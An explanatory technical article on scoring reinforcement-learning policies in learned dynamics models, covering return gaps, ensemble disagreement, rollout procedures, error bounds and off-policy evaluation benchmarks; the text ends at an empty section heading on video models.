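# Estimating a policy's return in learned dynamics models, and what disagreement between models shows

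## What does it mean to score a policy in a learned model?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program repeatedly chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is called a policy. A policy may steer a robot or set doses for a patient, and the people responsible for it usually want to know how well it will perform before they use it. If trials on the real system would be dangerous or costly, they can fit a model to records of the system's past operation, run the policy in that model, and add up the simulated rewards. The sum estimates the total reward the policy would receive in the real system. This estimate can be badly wrong, especially if the policy was trained in the same model. Comparing estimates from several models is one way to check it without access to the real system.

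### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

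Suppose a delivery robot must cross a hall from a door in the west wall to a door in the east wall. The state is the robot's position, and the actions are moves in the four compass directions. The reward is 100 at the east door, where the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ before it is added to the total, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a crossing in six moves is worth 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 53, and a crossing in ten moves is worth about 35.

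A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects in one episode. Chance may enter through the starting state, the dynamics or the policy itself, so the quantity of interest is the average over all of these, the expected return:

J(π, M) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

M stands for the real environment. Nothing in the hall is random, so there the expected return is simply the return.

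We compare two policies. The northern policy stays in the northern half of the hall, goes around a row of shelves, and arrives after ten moves with a return of 35. The southern policy takes a straight six-tile route across the southern half, but the floor there is waxed and the wheels slip, so the crossing actually takes fourteen moves and the return is only 23. The problem is to find out that the northern policy is better without driving either route.

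### When only a dataset is available

In the offline setting, nobody is allowed to try the policy out. The only evidence is a fixed dataset of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. An earlier decision-maker, called the behaviour policy, produced these records. In Levine and colleagues' medical example, the data are treatment histories and the behaviour policy is whatever the physicians did. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), a method for learning policies offline, allows a dataset to come from several behaviour policies and doesn't assume they are known. For the robot, suppose the log comes from an operator who always drove through the northern half.

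Scoring a new policy from such a log means estimating what would have happened under actions that the log does not contain, which Levine and colleagues call a counterfactual query. Statisticians call this task off-policy evaluation. One family of methods uses no model and instead reweights the recorded episodes, giving more weight to those that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this becomes impractical over long episodes because the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the behaviour policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin and the new policy always takes the first, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the new policy for twenty steps.

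A model avoids that growth because it can reuse the log's data about a state regardless of how the robot got there. But the log contains no southern drives to reweight, and a model fitted to it still has to extrapolate to predict them.

### The learned MDP and the return gap

A dynamics model is a function, fitted to the dataset, that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. Replacing the real dynamics with this model gives a complete simulated decision problem, called the learned MDP and written M̂. Kidambi and colleagues keep the real problem's states, actions, reward function and discount factor, and replace only the dynamics and, where necessary, the distribution of starting states. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the reward function, which adds a second source of error.

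J(π, M̂) is the expected return of policy π in the learned MDP M̂. For problems small enough to tabulate, one can estimate the dynamics and rewards, then compute the return as though the estimates were exact. Jiang and Xie call this procedure by its traditional name, certainty equivalence. In larger problems, one generates simulated trajectories, or rollouts, by alternating between the policy and the model, then averages their returns.

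The difference between the two expected returns is the return gap:

return gap = J(π, M̂) − J(π, M)

A positive gap means the model's score is too high. Timor and colleagues use the same phrase for the absolute value of the difference, which is enough to bound an error. The sign matters when the concern is that the errors are mostly overestimates.

Suppose that two models of the hall fit the northern records perfectly but differ in the southern half, where the log has no records that could rule out either one. In model A, each move covers a full tile everywhere, so the southern crossing takes six moves. In model B, a move in the southern half covers only half a tile, so the crossing takes twelve.

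| Policy | Real hall | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Southern | 23 | 53 | 28 |

The southern policy has a return gap of 30 in model A and 5 in model B. The northern policy has no gap in either model, although both models are wrong about half the floor.

An identity that Yu and colleagues proved in 2020 explains the zero. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a paper on taking patients off heart-support machines, restates it for two MDPs that share a reward function and differ in their dynamics:

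J(π, M̂) − J(π, M) = γ · E[G(s, a)]

Here G(s, a) is the difference between the policy's return in the real environment starting from the next state the model predicts and its return starting from the next state that really follows. The expectation is over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned MDP, with later visits weighted less. So an error at a state and action the policy never visits there adds nothing to the gap, and neither does an error that leads to a state from which the policy's real return would be the same. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. The same M̂ may therefore estimate one policy's return exactly and be useless for another.

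### Scoring, training and self-evaluation

People use learned models for several purposes, and a figure produced for one of them is easy to mistake for another.

In the simplest case, the policy is fixed before it is scored, having been written by hand or learned from demonstrations without using the model. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of learned video simulators as test beds for robot policies, studies this case. It measures each policy's success rate in real trials and in the simulator, and treats the correlation between the two as the central quantity. It uses success rate in place of return, but the comparison has the same form as comparing J(π, M̂) with J(π, M).

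Training a policy in a learned model, unlike scoring it, changes the policy step by step so that it earns a higher return in the model. Timor and colleagues call this training in imagination, and define it as updating the policy without any contact with the real environment. The resulting policy still has to be evaluated.

Self-evaluation means scoring a policy in the same model or models used to train it, so the score can be taken directly from the training run. In the hall example, training in model A selects the southern route because the model predicts a return of 53 for it and 35 for the northern route. Self-evaluation then reports 53, but the real return is 23, less than the northern route would have earned. Training in model B selects the northern route, and self-evaluation correctly reports 35. Nothing in either training run shows which score is correct. Model A's mistake about the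 floor led training to choose the southern route and also inflated that route's score, an effect known as model exploitation.

Recent surveys hold that evaluating a policy in the model that trained it is not enough on its own to validate the policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states, "A model that trains a policy cannot by itself certify it", because training optimises the policy against the errors that an audit would have to detect. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value of a model's evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of what it evaluates and whether the simulated conditions cover those of actual use. *Physical AI* (2026) calls for real or held-out interaction to evaluate policies trained in imagination. These arguments are based on how training works and do not establish how large the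 error usually is.

Some applications fall between the categories. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, fitted models to sensor logs from a water treatment plant in Alberta in order to choose settings, such as the learning rate, for a program that would afterwards learn on the live data. They stress that the model does not optimise the policy that goes into service. Yet in their formulation each candidate setting earns its score by learning inside the model, so the thing under test is not a fixed policy either. What protects the method is that it asks for less. The model has only to put the settings in the right order, and the scores themselves may be off. (The program in their experiments predicted sensor readings and controlled nothing, so its score was prediction error rather than reward.)

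### Why fit more than one model

Nobody could tell from model A alone that the southern score of 53 rests on a guess, but comparing the two models shows that they disagree. This is why people fit an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from the same dataset but differ in some detail of the fitting.

Ensembles vary in size and in how their models are made to differ. Kidambi and colleagues trained four neural networks that differed in their initial weights and in the order they received the data. Coblin and colleagues cut their log into five consecutive blocks and built five models, each leaving out a different block. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a much larger pool of 100 models independently on one dataset and draws smaller ensembles from it.

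The members agree where data are plentiful because any network that reproduces many recorded moves across the same few tiles must make nearly the same predictions there. Fitting imposes no such constraint away from the data, so a network's predictions on the southern tiles depend on its initial weights and on how it happens to extend the pattern it learned in the north. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The data determine a model only on the state-action pairs they contain, which leaves a set of plausible models that agree on those pairs and differ elsewhere.

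They also show this with a choice between two slot-machine arms, about the smallest case possible. Every record in their dataset came from one arm, which paid out half the time. An ensemble of reward models trained on these records gave closely matching estimates for that arm, but the spread of their estimates for the other arm was about ten times as large.

However, the ensemble members need not disagree. They share a dataset and usually an architecture, so two networks can extend a pattern in the same wrong way. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measures uncertainty by the range of its models' reward predictions, explicitly assumes that models tend to differ on poorly informed transitions and agree on well-informed ones. The size of the spread is also hard to interpret because its scale depends on the task, as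 *UNIQ* (2026) points out.

### Domains and domain dependence

The real hall, model A and model B are three versions of the same problem, with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. Each version is called a domain. The term comes from robotics, where *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) uses it for an environment with one particular setting of its physical parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients or time delays. The term also fits a learned model, which fully specifies the dynamics even though it has no explicit friction parameter.

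Domain dependence is the amount by which a policy's estimated return changes when one learned model replaces another. It is zero for the northern policy and 25 for the southern policy, whose estimates are 53 and 28. Computing it requires only the two models, whereas computing the return gap also requires the real return. The southern policy's return gap is 30 in model A and 5 in model B. If the second model had the same error as model A, the domain dependence would be zero, but the gap would still be 30.

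"Domain dependence" is a working term, and published work measures the same idea, or a similar one, under other names. Muratore and colleagues write about a policy's transferability and its over-fitting to the domains used in training. Their main quantity, the simulation optimization bias, is closely related. It compares the best score attainable on a finite sample of domains with the best attainable on average over all of them, so it describes a search for policies, whereas domain dependence describes a single fixed policy. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) classes its pairing of a real environment with an imperfect simulator as "off-dynamics" reinforcement learning, the study of transfer between MDPs with different dynamics.

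In offline reinforcement learning, the idea mostly appears inside the objective a policy maximises. Ni and colleagues contrast two such objectives, the return in the worst of the plausible models and the average return over them. The two are equal for a policy without domain dependence. The southern policy has a worst-case return of 28 and an average of about 41, compared with 35 for the northern policy, so the choice of route depends entirely on how one treats disagreement between the models.

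## How is a return computed from rollouts?

Counting moves is enough to score a route through the hall, but most problems involve chance and states made up of dozens of numbers, so people average the returns of simulated rollouts. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021) gives pseudocode for this procedure. Its inputs are a policy, a model, a set of start states, a discount factor γ, a horizon H (the number of moves per episode) and the number of rollouts n.

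1. Draw a start state and set the running total to zero.
2. Sample an action from the policy in the current state.
3. Sample the next state and the reward from the model, given that state and action.
4. Multiply the reward by γᵗ, where t is the number of earlier moves in the rollout, and add it to the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the predicted state until the rollout has H moves.
6. Repeat the whole process until there are n totals, and average them.

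Step 4 of the pseudocode does not discount the first move's reward, whereas the hall's scores discount it once. A six-move crossing is therefore worth 59 under the pseudocode's convention rather than 53. This raises every return in the hall by the same factor, so the policies keep the same order. But if a model score used one convention and the real return used the other, they would differ even if the model were perfect.

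The estimate also depends on the start states. Ni and colleagues take these from the dataset, so they don't need to model the start-state distribution. But when they train a policy, they start rollouts from any point in a recorded episode, because rollouts from the beginning seldom reach the later states accurately. The average return over such starts is not the expected return of an episode. For example, a robot that starts one tile from the east door scores 90 regardless of which route it would have taken from the west.

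### Rewards and endings

The designers of a task often write the reward function themselves. The main job is then to learn the dynamics, as Luo, Xu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A known reward function removes one source of error, provided that the simulated state contains everything the function needs. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), Singh tested a published dynamics model of a four-legged robot but could not check its predicted returns, because the reward compares the robot's motion with a velocity command that the released data omit.

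If the reward formula is unknown, the model has to predict the reward as well. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as one more dimension of the state and give it the same weight as the other dimensions when fitting the model. They therefore don't have to tune a separate weight, which is hard without access to the real environment.

The rule for ending an episode can change the score even more. If the simulated episode did not end at the east door and the robot collected another 100 on every later move, the six-move crossing would score 531 instead of 53. Ni and colleagues assume that the rule is known and apply it to every simulated transition. They also distinguish termination, after which all rewards are zero, from truncation, where a time limit stops an episode that could have continued. Treating a truncation as a termination leaves out the rewards that would have followed.

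A model can learn the rule for ending an episode only if its training data mark where episodes end. The dataset that Singh used joins ten episodes end to end, and its termination column contains only zeros. As a result, 352 of its 9,961 training windows run from the end of one episode into the start of the next. Training on those windows did not measurably worsen the forecasts, but a model could not learn from the termination column when to stop. The evaluation code also mistakenly paired each state with the action from one step earlier, which raised the released model's one-step error by 55%.

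### Full-length and short rollouts

A full-length rollout relies on the model for every move. The alternative is to simulate H moves and fill in the rest with a value function Q, a separately learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state and action:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H)

Zhang and colleagues use this form for planning, with ten simulated moves followed by Q. If γ is 0.99 and the rewards are constant, the ten-move rollout contributes about 10% of the estimate and Q contributes the other 90%. With a 500-move rollout, Q contributes less than 1%. The rollout length H therefore determines whether the estimate's errors come mostly from the model or from the value function.

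Methods differ in how long they run rollouts. Luo and colleagues explain that some keep rollouts below ten steps because model error grows with length. Ni and colleagues argue for long rollouts when training has no built-in pessimism, because learned value functions tend to overestimate actions outside the data and a long rollout gives those estimates less weight. They stop a rollout when the models disagree about the next step more than they do anywhere in the dataset, which typically allowed dozens to hundreds of steps. With a much stricter threshold, training collapsed on 16 datasets, and the value estimates were far above the returns the policies achieved.

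Their experiments concern training. When scoring finished policies, it also matters that a value function describes a single policy and has to be learned again for the next one, while one dynamics model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can score any number of policies.

### All state dimensions at once, or one at a time

Most dynamics models output a mean and a variance for each dimension of the next state, and step 3 samples each dimension independently. This can produce states that never occur. Suppose a robot's wheel slips on half of its moves, and each slip both shortens the move and turns the robot. In the recorded data, a move is short exactly when the robot turns. Independent sampling produces short moves and turns at the right rates, but half of the sampled moves are either short without a turn or full-length with one.

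Zhang and colleagues instead predict the dimensions in sequence, so the turn can depend on the length already sampled. This autoregressive model needs one pass through the network per dimension, which makes rollouts slower. On all nine simulated control tasks, it assigned higher probability than the standard model to transitions withheld from training, and extra parameters did not explain the advantage. It also estimated returns better on most of the tasks.

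### One model per move or one per episode

With an ensemble, step 3 also involves choosing which model makes the prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes two schemes. A rollout can either draw a new member of the ensemble at every step or keep the same member throughout.

Using one model per episode estimates the average of the members' returns, J(π, M̂₁), J(π, M̂₂) and so on. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* shows in an equation that using a new model at each step instead estimates the return in a single MDP whose transition probabilities are the average of the members' probabilities.

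For example, each of the six tiles on the southern route takes one move in model A and two in model B. Suppose the east door may also close after a fixed number of moves.

| Southern route | One model per episode | New model at each move |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, door always open | 41 | 42 |
| Rollouts that arrive within nine moves | 50% | 91% |
| Rollouts that arrive within six moves | 50% | 1.6% |

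With one model per episode, the robot crosses in either six moves or twelve, so half the rollouts meet either deadline. With a new model at each move, fast and slow moves mix, and most crossings take about eight. Arriving within six moves requires drawing model A six times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 64. The two methods happen to give similar averages when the door stays open, but with a deadline, either method can give the higher average, depending on when the door closes.

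*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two averages are equal if the uncertainty about one state's transitions is independent of the uncertainty about another's, and no episode visits a state twice. A table with a separate entry for each state can meet the first condition. A neural network usually does not, because it generalises from one state to another. Model A is too fast on every southern tile, so its errors on those tiles are not independent.

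Keeping one model per episode also fits the problem better, since the real floor does not change between moves. Chua and colleagues make this argument and add that it separates two kinds of uncertainty. The spread among one model's rollouts reflects randomness in the task, and the spread between the models' averages reflects a lack of data. Computing a policy's domain dependence also requires keeping one model per episode, with a separate average for each model.

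Published results use different schemes. Zhang and colleagues followed an earlier method, MBPO, for their ensemble of four models, and Ni and colleagues describe methods of that type as drawing a new model at each step. The code that Singh examined instead feeds every member the ensemble's average prediction. In the hall, each move would then cover three quarters of a tile and the crossing would take eight moves, which neither model predicts. Averaging also puts all members back in the same state after every step, so their disagreement cannot build up over the rollout.

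### Sampling error and model error

The average over n rollouts differs from the real expected return for two reasons:

average − J(π, M) = [average − J(π, M̂)] + [J(π, M̂) − J(π, M)]

The first bracket is sampling error, also called Monte Carlo error, which arises because n is finite. Its typical size is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual returns divided by √n. The second bracket is the return gap, which does not depend on n.

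Suppose 100 rollouts in a noisier version of model A have an average return of 53, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20/√100 = 2, and with 10,000 rollouts it falls to 0.2. This measures only sampling error, not error in the model. If the real expected return is 23, the estimate is still about 30 too high after 10,000 rollouts. Simulated rollouts usually take little compute, so model error tends to matter more than sampling error.

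A small standard error can be a symptom of a poor model, because the spread among rollouts depends partly on the variance the model predicts. Singh found that the loss function in the four-legged robot's code is lowest when the predicted variance is zero, regardless of the real noise. Rollouts from a model fitted with this loss differ little unless the start states or the policy's actions differ.

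Pooling rollouts from an ensemble has a similar effect. The returns from fifty southern crossings in model A and fifty in model B average 41, with a standard error of about 1.2. The estimate looks precise, although no rollout had a return close to 41.

### How large can the gap be?

The simulation lemma, a result from 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment in terms of the model's one-step error. The proof replaces the real environment with the model one step at a time.

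Let W_k be the policy's expected return if the model generates the first k transitions and the real environment generates all later ones. W₀ is then the real return J(π, M), and W_k approaches J(π, M̂) as k grows. The gap is the sum of the changes along the way, in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

J(π, M̂) − J(π, M) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

W_k and W_{k+1} have the same first k transitions and the same dynamics after transition k + 1. They differ only in whether that one transition comes from the real environment or from the model. If V(s) is the policy's real expected return from state s, then

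W_{k+1} − W_k = γᵏ⁺¹ · E[V(next state from the model) − V(next state from reality)]

Now suppose that rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max, so that V lies between 0 and R_max/(1−γ). Suppose also that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance ε of the real one. This means that moving at most a share ε of the probability turns one distribution into the other. Each unit of probability moved changes the expected value by at most R_max/(1−γ), so the change from W_k to W_{k+1} is at most γᵏ⁺¹εR_max/(1−γ). The powers γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1−γ), and therefore

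|J(π, M̂) − J(π, M)| ≤ γεR_max/(1−γ)²

The factor 1/(1−γ) is squared because one copy represents the number of steps on which the model can err, and the other represents the return at stake at each step. An error in a learned reward has a smaller effect. According to Luo and colleagues, a reward model that is off by at most ε_R adds at most ε_R/(1−γ) to the error in the estimated return.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound on the error in the return is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible return is 100. So even if a model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step, the lemma doesn't rule out an error almost as large as the largest possible return.

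Part of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument keeps charging for new errors after the model and reality have already parted, and so counts more than the whole probability. Their corrected bound for known rewards and R_max = 1 is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

which gives 49.7 for the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible, because they construct a case that reaches it. In the real environment, a state pays 1 at every step forever, for a return of 100. The model has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing forever, and its return is only 50.3.

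That case requires every error to shift the return in the same direction and remove all future reward. Real models can have much larger one-step errors and a much smaller return gap. Models A and B are wrong about every southern move, so ε is 1 there, but the northern policy has no return gap in either model.

Also, nobody can measure ε from the log, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those without data. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the bound that uses the average error on the data instead, but it adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a departure of only 0.01 (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions) makes that term about 2,800, when the return itself can be at most 100. Such bounds are useful in proofs, but they provide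 very little information about the error to expect from a particular model.

### Why errors compound

The lemma treats each wrong transition as a separate loss. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) instead divides the error in a single step's expected reward into a response error, where the simulator gives the wrong reward for the right states, and a state-displacement error, where the simulated process has drifted into different states. In the hall, the reward function is known, so all of the error is displacement. After six southern moves, model A places the robot at the door, while the real robot is less than halfway across.

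Displacement can feed on itself because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps under the same actions. If the model adds an error of at most ε per step, and one step of the dynamics stretches an existing difference by at most a factor L, then

e_{k+1} ≤ L·e_k + ε

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) uses a recursion of this form for systems of linked components, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding growth rate for general dynamics. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the total error never exceeds 0.1 if L is 0.9, because old errors fade. If L is 1, the errors add up to 0.5. If L is 1.1, the upper limit on the total is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the error of a single step.

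L is also a worst case and a poor predictor of what happens in practice. Song and Cai estimated a similar factor for seven kinds of network. It was highest, at about 225, for networks in which every component is linked to every other, yet errors on those networks did not grow between 4 and 32 steps. The factor was only 24 for networks with a few heavily connected hubs, where rollouts diverged in all three runs.

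The added error ε need not stay constant either. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of drone control, notes that the model makes each prediction from a state shifted by all the earlier errors. That state may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's one-step error can be much larger. Ni and colleagues saw this in a model of a simulated running robot, whose predicted states grew without limit after about ten steps. Normalising the network's internal features stopped the growth by limiting how far the prediction can move in one step, but it does not make the remaining predictions correct.

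Large state errors do not always mean a large gap between the estimated and true return. If a walking robot's simulated gait falls half a stride behind the real one, its joint angles will be wrong at almost every moment, but its average speed may be right. If the reward measures speed, the estimated return will then be nearly right too.

### Training on multi-step predictions

A dynamics model is usually trained to predict the next state from a real state and action in the log, with a penalty on the prediction error. In a rollout, however, every step after the first starts from the model's own prediction, which never happens during this training. Multi-step training removes the mismatch. The model starts from a real state and predicts several steps in a row from its own outputs, with a penalty on the error at each step. This favours parameters that keep small errors from growing, even if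 they make the first step less accurate.

Singh compared the two methods on recordings of the four-legged robot, ten episodes of 20 seconds each. Both versions had the same architecture, and multi-step training used eight-step forecasts. Singh held each episode out of training once and used it for testing. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the models trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of those trained on their own predictions, which did better on all ten episodes.

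The ratio partly reflects how badly one-step training failed. On two held-out episodes that Singh examined more closely, the one-step models did worse at that range than always guessing the average state, while the multi-step models did better. On short test windows, the one-step models were slightly better at predicting a single step, though this held on only six of the ten episodes. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well over a long rollout.

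The experiment covers one robot with one gait and measures errors in states, not returns. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing robot-manipulation models over 100 steps. A model trained only on its own recursive predictions degraded less than a baseline whose predictions began to deviate substantially around step 50. A more elaborate training scheme preserved even more detail.

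A model can also avoid feeding its predictions back in by taking a whole sequence of actions and predicting all the resulting states at once, as Luo and colleagues describe. This function is harder to learn, and it is awkward to use for policy evaluation because a policy can't choose its second action until the second state is known. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews these and other remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding error. Abrupt changes such as contact between objects remain especially hard to predict, since a tiny error in position can determine whether the contact happens.

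## How close are the estimates for policies not trained in the model?

The bounds on the return gap are too loose to predict the error of a particular model, so researchers measure it. They score a set of policies in a learned model, run the same policies in the real environment, and compare the returns. Policies made without the model were not selected for doing well in it, so the errors in their estimated returns have other causes, such as missing data, wrong rewards and compounding prediction errors, but can still be large.

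In many of these experiments, the "real" environment is itself a physics simulator or a text game, because running it takes few resources. The learned model is still trained only on the fixed dataset, so the comparison works the same way.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose four policies have real returns of 10, 20, 30 and 35, and two learned models, C and D, give the following estimates.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
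|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real return | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Model C | 60 | 65 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Model D | 12 | 18 | 33 | 31 |

Absolute error is the distance between the estimated and the real return, usually averaged over the policies. It is about 43 for model C and 2.75 for model D. Because it has no sign, it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the pairs of estimated and real returns fit a straight line. Model C's estimates always equal 55 plus half the real return, so its r is exactly 1 despite the large errors. Model D's r is 0.96.

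Spearman correlation, also called rank correlation, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. It is 1 for Model C, which ranks all the policies correctly, and 0.8 for Model D, which swaps the two best.

Regret@k measures how much real return is lost by using the model's estimates to narrow the set to k policies. It is the best real return in the whole set minus the best real return among the k policies with the highest estimates. Model D gives policy 3 the highest estimate, so its regret@1 is 35 − 30 = 5. Its regret@2 is 0 because its top two include policy 4, which has the best real return.

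Mean maximum rank violation, which some robotics studies use, weights each ranking mistake by the real difference in return between the two policies. For each policy, it takes the largest such difference among the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, then averages the results over all policies. For model D this gives (0 + 0 + 5 + 5)/4 = 2.5. Swapping two policies with nearly equal returns hardly changes this measure, but it can lower the Spearman correlation considerably.

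Which model is better depends on how the estimates will be used. Model C is perfect for choosing among the four policies. But if a policy needs a return of at least 50 to be worth using, we would wrongly accept all four using model C's estimates and correctly reject them all using model D's.

### Simulated control tasks

In 2021 Fu and colleagues published DOPE (Deep Off-Policy Evaluation), a benchmark that compares methods on shared datasets and on policies of widely varying quality. It scores each method by absolute error, rank correlation and regret@k.

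Zhang and colleagues followed its protocol on nine tasks. The smallest, swinging up a pole on a cart, has 5 state dimensions and 40,000 recorded transitions, and the largest, a running humanoid, has 67 dimensions and 3 million transitions. The policies came from four learning algorithms that use no dynamics model. They compared their autoregressive models with standard feedforward models, which predict all the state dimensions at once. For each type, they trained 48 versions per task and kept the one that gave the highest probability to withheld transitions.

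| Task | Rank correlation, feedforward | Rank correlation, autoregressive | Absolute error, feedforward | Absolute error, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.83 | 0.91 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Cheetah run | 0.64 | 0.74 | 13.6 | 4.6 |
| Finger turn (hard) | 0.08 | 0.57 | 36.0 | 22.9 |
| Fish swim | 0.95 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Humanoid run | 0.35 | 0.90 | 30.1 | 21.0 |

The reward at each step in these tasks is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.995, so no return can exceed 200. An error of 5 is therefore small, but an error of 30 could easily exceed the difference between a good policy and a mediocre one.

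Across all nine tasks, the autoregressive model had the best median on every measure. The feedforward model had a median rank correlation of 0.64 and did worse overall than fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a separate value function for each policy and uses no dynamics model. The feedforward model did worst on a task in which a simulated arm inserts a peg, with a rank correlation of −0.56 and an average error of 121. Importance sampling, which reweights recorded episodes, had an error of 13 on that task. The autoregressive model also had a negative rank correlation on one task, which involved inserting a ball.

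Better results on one measure can come with worse results on another. The autoregressive model ranked the humanoid policies better than the cheetah policies (0.90 against 0.74), yet its error on the humanoid was more than four times as large. On the finger task it had a much higher rank correlation than the feedforward model but chose worse, which can happen when a ranking is right about most policies but misses the best ones. Its normalised regret@5 was 0.63, against 0.43 for the feedforward model, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst policies.

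Someone with only a dataset can check how well each model fits withheld transitions before using it to estimate returns. Zhang and colleagues tested all 96 models on each of four tasks and found that the models with the best fit generally gave accurate estimates. Among the rest, fit was a poor predictor of accuracy.

### Newer models and older estimators

These models learned each task from scratch. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, tested whether data from other robots helps. They trained a model called TrajWorld on 1.3 million trajectories from 80 simulated environments, then fine-tuned it separately on 15 datasets from three simulated robots that were not in those environments: a hopper, a walker and a running robot called HalfCheetah. Each robot had five datasets, recorded from behaviour ranging from random to expert. They then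 scored DOPE's policies with 2,000-step rollouts.

On average over the 15 datasets, TrajWorld had a lower normalised error and a higher rank correlation than all the other methods tested. It was often much better at ranking policies than at estimating their returns. After fine-tuning on random HalfCheetah data, it reached a rank correlation of 0.94 with an average error of 1,059. Another model had a smaller error, 842, but a rank correlation of only 0.76. With expert HalfCheetah data, TrajWorld's rank correlation was again 0.94, and its error was 841.

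The training data strongly affected the error. For an ordinary ensemble of feedforward networks, the two largest errors for each robot came from the random and expert datasets. On the walker, these errors were 356 and 344, compared with 131 to 210 for the other three datasets. This is probably because the tested policies range from poor to good, and the random and expert datasets contain few of the states that most of these policies reach.

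TrajWorld divides the range of each variable in its training data into bins, so it can't predict a value outside that range. If it is trained only on records of poor policies, it can't predict that a good policy will earn a higher reward at any step than the highest in those records. Yin and colleagues suspect that this is why TrajWorld did slightly worse than its best rival on regret@1, which depends on recognising the top policy.

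*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the model generates an episode. It uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. The model generates the episode in segments of about eight time steps, each starting from the last state of the previous one. During denoising, the method pushes the actions towards those the new policy would choose and away from those typical of the behaviour policy. A separate network predicts the rewards.

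They compared this method with six others on five tasks, using ten policies for each of the three robot tasks. The method came first in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and measure. The HalfCheetah results show why a single measure is not enough. The error column below gives the logarithm of the error, so a lower number means a smaller error.

| Method, on HalfCheetah | Log error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
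|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model, one step at a time | −0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Diffusion over whole episodes | −1.47 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| STITCH-OPE | −0.85 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Density ratio estimation | −1.19 | 0.80 | below 0.01 |

A different method does best on each measure. The diffusion model that generates whole episodes has the smallest error but ranks the policies poorly, and STITCH-OPE ranks them best. Density ratio estimation makes the best choice of policy. It uses no dynamics model and instead reweights the recorded states and actions by how much more often the new policy would visit them.

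All the methods became less accurate over longer episodes. On the hopper, the one-step model's log error rose from −3.66 for 128 steps to −1.24 for 1,000 steps, an elevenfold increase if the logarithms are natural. Part of this increase reflects scale, because Goli and colleagues normalised all the episode lengths in the same way, and with a constant reward per step the return itself would grow about fivefold over that range. The rest fits the earlier account of compounding error, but importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, which don't generate rollouts, also got worse.

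### Video models as test beds for robots

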